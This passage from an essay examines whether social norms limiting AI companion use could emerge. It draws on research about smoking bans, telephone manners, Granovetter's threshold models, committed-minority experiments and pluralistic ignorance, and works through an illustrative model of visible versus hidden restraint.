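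Wanting a norm is not enough to produce one. If one diner tells a smoker off, all the diners get cleaner air but only she risks a quarrel, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. Coleman thought people who know one another can overcome this problem by acting together and backing each other up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a similar hypothesis, that norms of cooperation emerge in small, close-knit groups whose members keep dealing with each other.

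This fits the older cases fairly well. Late email burdened everyone on a BCG team, and the team met weekly to discuss it. A long evening of television mostly affected the person watching, and adults hardly limited one another's viewing.

A man tells ChatGPT about his day at eleven at night while his family is asleep. He isn't holding up a line or keeping a colleague from her dinner, and nobody has to answer him. On Coleman's account, other people have little reason to want a norm against this.

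In his work on telephone manners, Gary Marx argues that manners show respect for another person, so they need at least two participants and an audience. He writes that individuals "can not show bad manners toward themselves". The penalty for bad manners is that somebody thinks less of you, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that person. In 1994 Marx observed that people felt freer to be rude to automated telephone systems, partly because a machine could not retaliate.

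Norms can also arise without harm to others. In *How to integrate theories of norm emergence* (2026), Opp argues that some arise as signals of commitment to a group, and gives the Hells Angels motorcycle club as an example. The artists who strongly opposed AI, and whose friend hid his AI companion from them, may have had a norm of this kind. His conversations with it did them no harm, but rejecting AI was perhaps part of belonging to their circle. In his case the norm led mainly to lying. Such a norm could spread without any evidence that companions are harmful.

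### The people who are not in the conversation

A private chat can still harm people outside it. If the man has told ChatGPT everything by midnight, he may have little left to tell his wife. A friend who used to get his calls may miss them, and his daughter may learn not to interrupt him when he is typing. These are harms to others in Coleman's sense, and they could be greater than the annoyance of a long call on a party line.

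It is uncertain how much AI companions affect users' social connection and their families. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots had no discernible effect on users' social connection, but their trial lasted only a month and did not measure effects on users' families.

Even if the harms are large, they are difficult to organise against. A diner can smell smoke, but a wife whose husband talks to her less may blame his work rather than his AI companion. Coleman's diners also share a room, whereas partners of companion users mostly don't know each other and can each judge only from their own case. Parents at a school can organise more easily because they can meet.

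Closeness may make objecting harder too. Opp raises the possibility that people are more willing to sanction someone they know than a stranger, but only up to a point, because they tolerate a lot from close friends. *Smoking and Social Interaction*, an economics discussion paper, describes a similar situation in a theoretical model, where non-smokers stay with smokers and do not ask them to stop, even though the smoke bothers them more than they enjoy the company.

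A couple can still make a rule without waiting for everyone else. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish between how people treat strangers and how they treat friends and family. Norms among strangers depend on widely shared habits of approval and disapproval, which no individual can change alone. Norms within a family depend on the members' history together, and one person can change them considerably. A wife who asks her spouse to tell her about a bad day before telling an AI companion may see the change that week. The rule would apply only to their household, and the neighbours would probably never hear of it.

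### What it took to change smoking

Far fewer adults in rich countries smoke now than in the 1960s. Taxes, medical evidence and limits on advertising contributed, so norms explain only part of the decline. The effect of norms is easiest to see in where people smoke.

Norway tightened its smoking law in 1988, and Nyborg and Rege report that norms there shifted afterward. Their paper *On Social Norms* (2003) explains the shift with a model in which smokers weigh the inconvenience of being considerate against the approval it earns them. Non-smokers mind smoke more when they are less used to it, so once a law reduces smoke in some places, they become less tolerant of it even where the law does not apply. Smokers then begin going outside there too. An earlier version of the paper, *The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, predicted that smokers would remain considerate even if the government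 repealed the law.

*New analysis shows social norms can cross tipping points faster* (2016), a press release about a later paper led by Nyborg, describes a similar change in Sweden and Britain. Formal enforcement was limited, but smokers came to expect disapproval and went outside to smoke, even at private homes. Greece's 2010 smoking ban failed, possibly because people did not expect it to change what others disapproved of. One would expect this from Bicchieri's definition.

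The smoking norm had advantages that a norm about companions would lack. Smoke is visible, it smells, and it harms whoever breathes it. Moving smokers outside also made smoking less pleasant and less convenient. Scientific American describes New York office workers taking the lift down and leaving the building for a cigarette instead of lighting one at their desks. Leaving the room to talk to a companion may instead improve the conversation, because it gives the user quiet and privacy.

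Nyborg and Rege's mechanism might still work within a family. People who have had a few evenings of undivided attention may become less willing to put up with a distracted partner. It could also work in reverse, because someone who grows up with distracted company may not notice anything missing, much as people who often experienced phubbing were more likely to think it normal.

### How much hidden restraint matters

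The same press release points out that approval and disapproval have less effect on behaviour that others cannot see. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps show how large this difference could be.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), each person has a threshold, the share of a group that must do something before they will do it too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot regardless, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two, only the first person would riot. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

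To apply this to AI companions, suppose that 10% of a group limit their use whatever anyone else does. The other 90% have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Let *r* be the share of the whole group who limit their use, and let *v* be the share of those people whose restraint others can see. The visible share is then *vr*, and so the same fraction of the 90% have thresholds low enough to join in. The group settles where

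*r* = 0.1 + 0.9*vr*, which gives *r* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*v*).

The two groups have the same preferences but differ in how much restraint people can see. If they can see all of it (*v* = 1), the share rises from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually reaches 100%. If they can see only half (*v* = 0.5), it rises from 10% to 14.5%, then 16.5%, and settles at about 18%.

The share of people who limit their use rises most when nearly all the restraint is visible. It settles at about 36% when *v* is 80%, and at about 53% when *v* is 90%. Doubling the committed group helps much less than doubling visibility. With 20% committed and half the restraint visible, only a third of everyone in the group ends up limiting their use.

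The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. Each person either limits their use or does not. Thresholds never change, and everyone watches the whole group equally. People also count only the restraint they can see. If they knew that half of it was hidden, they could double what they saw to estimate the true level, and the group would reach 100% after all.

The even spread of thresholds matters just as much. If none of the other 90% would join until at least 15% had, the share would stay at 10% even with full visibility. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, slightly more than half would have at most one rioter. Two schools with similar pupils could likewise end up with different norms by chance. Somewhat reassuringly, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual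 behaviour can make the collective outcome more predictable.

Friends can also matter more than strangers. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join once half the crowd has, but only 48 of 100 people have joined. He knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 have joined. If he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he perceives the share as 52.5% and joins. A group of friends might therefore adopt a limit that the wider society ignores. The ten-family rule in Wait Until 8th uses similar logic.

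The model works equally well for behaviour that increases use. BlackBerry users could see colleagues answering email at night, so constant availability spread. With AI companions, both use and restraint are mostly hidden, but restraint is slightly harder to see because users can post screenshots of their conversations, while restraint leaves little to post. What people see online may therefore make use look more common than it is.

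### Committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established convention. The researchers divided 194 people, recruited online, into ten groups. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name.

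The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different name. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, between 72% and 100% had adopted it. In one pair of groups, one extra minority member made the difference between failure and success.

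The experiment by Centola and colleagues does not show that limits on AI companions will spread once a quarter of users adopt them, and the researchers say that 25% is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to either name and lost money whenever they failed to match. People who confide in a chatbot do not need to match anyone, and they may lose something they value by giving it up. The experiment is more relevant to shared habits, such as whether everyone at a table puts their phone away. Even there, a committed minority could overturn a limit in the same way that it could establish one.

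### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

People may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. Male students' attitudes also moved over time towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises these results and tests what happens when students learn that they have misjudged their peers.

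At Princeton, 452 new students attended discussions about alcohol, and researchers randomly chose which of two kinds each discussion would be. In one kind, students learned that their peers were less comfortable with drinking than they seemed and talked about why. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had attended the first kind reported drinking significantly less than the others. That discussion seems to have weakened the pressure to drink rather than set a new, lower standard. Only some of the students answered the later questionnaire, and because they were describing their own drinking, a few may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

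Students may misjudge how much their peers drink as well as what their peers think of drinking. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes a survey of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, in which sometimes more than 70% overestimated their peers' drinking. One researcher attributed this to students judging by the few drinkers they notice most.

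Correcting such beliefs about AI companions could either reduce or increase use. If teenagers privately dislike confiding in chatbots but think their friends are happy with it, telling them the truth should encourage restraint. But many adult users seem to fear disapproval and may overestimate it. In Pew's survey, many Americans took neither side on whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people. A user who learned this might hide less and perhaps talk to a companion more. Before anyone tried to copy the Princeton discussions, researchers would have to ask teenagers and adults separately what they think and what they believe others think.

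### What is new about AI companions

Many of the manners around confiding protect the listener. People apologise for calling late, ask how the other person is, and try not to talk about their divorce every week. When someone confides in an AI companion, there is no human listener to protect. In Coleman's terms, the person with the most obvious reason to want a norm is absent.

AI companions also keep improving. A telephone conversation in 1930 was much like one in 1910, which gave people time to settle how to behave. Marx thought that manners never fully catch up when technology keeps changing. Someone who avoids chatbots because they give clumsy advice has less reason to avoid them once the advice is good. A norm based on how companions affect other people would last longer than one based on their current faults.

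People often decide how to treat a new technology by what it resembles. Marx notes that telephone conversations eventually got the same privacy protection as sealed letters, although some people had argued that they were more like postcards. An AI companion could resemble a diary, a therapist or a lover, and each comparison brings different expectations. Hardly anyone would limit how much a friend writes in a diary, but a husband may well object to his wife having a lover. British opinion on whether sexual chat with an AI is cheating suggests that people have not yet settled on one of these comparisons.

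Limits are harder to set on general assistants because a worker may use the same program to write reports and to talk through her complaints. Her employer can hardly ask her to stop using it, and a colleague who glances at her screen cannot easily tell which she is doing. A rule would have to restrict what people use the program for, and such rules have worked poorly among adults.

However, AI companions can also have built-in limits. Unlike a telephone, which carried gossip and business calls alike, a chatbot can respond differently to a request for comfort and a request for a spreadsheet. Leibo and colleagues compare this to forum moderation, except that the chatbot moderates its own output. It could suggest calling a friend, become less effusive late at night or stop at an hour the user chose in advance. Stopping at a chosen hour resembles the app limits in *Digital Addiction* and does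 not require anyone else to monitor the user.

Suppliers may remove such limits, and users may get round them, as Replika's users did. The limits are not themselves norms, but they could help norms to form. If a family knew that all their AI companions switched off during dinner, each member could rely on the others' restraint without checking. In the model above, this would raise *v* for that hour.

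Making restraint visible at other times would usually reveal use too, and many people confide in a chatbot because nobody else will know. A company that certified users' restraint would also have to keep sensitive records. Users could avoid some of this exposure by sharing only their total weekly hours with one trusted friend.
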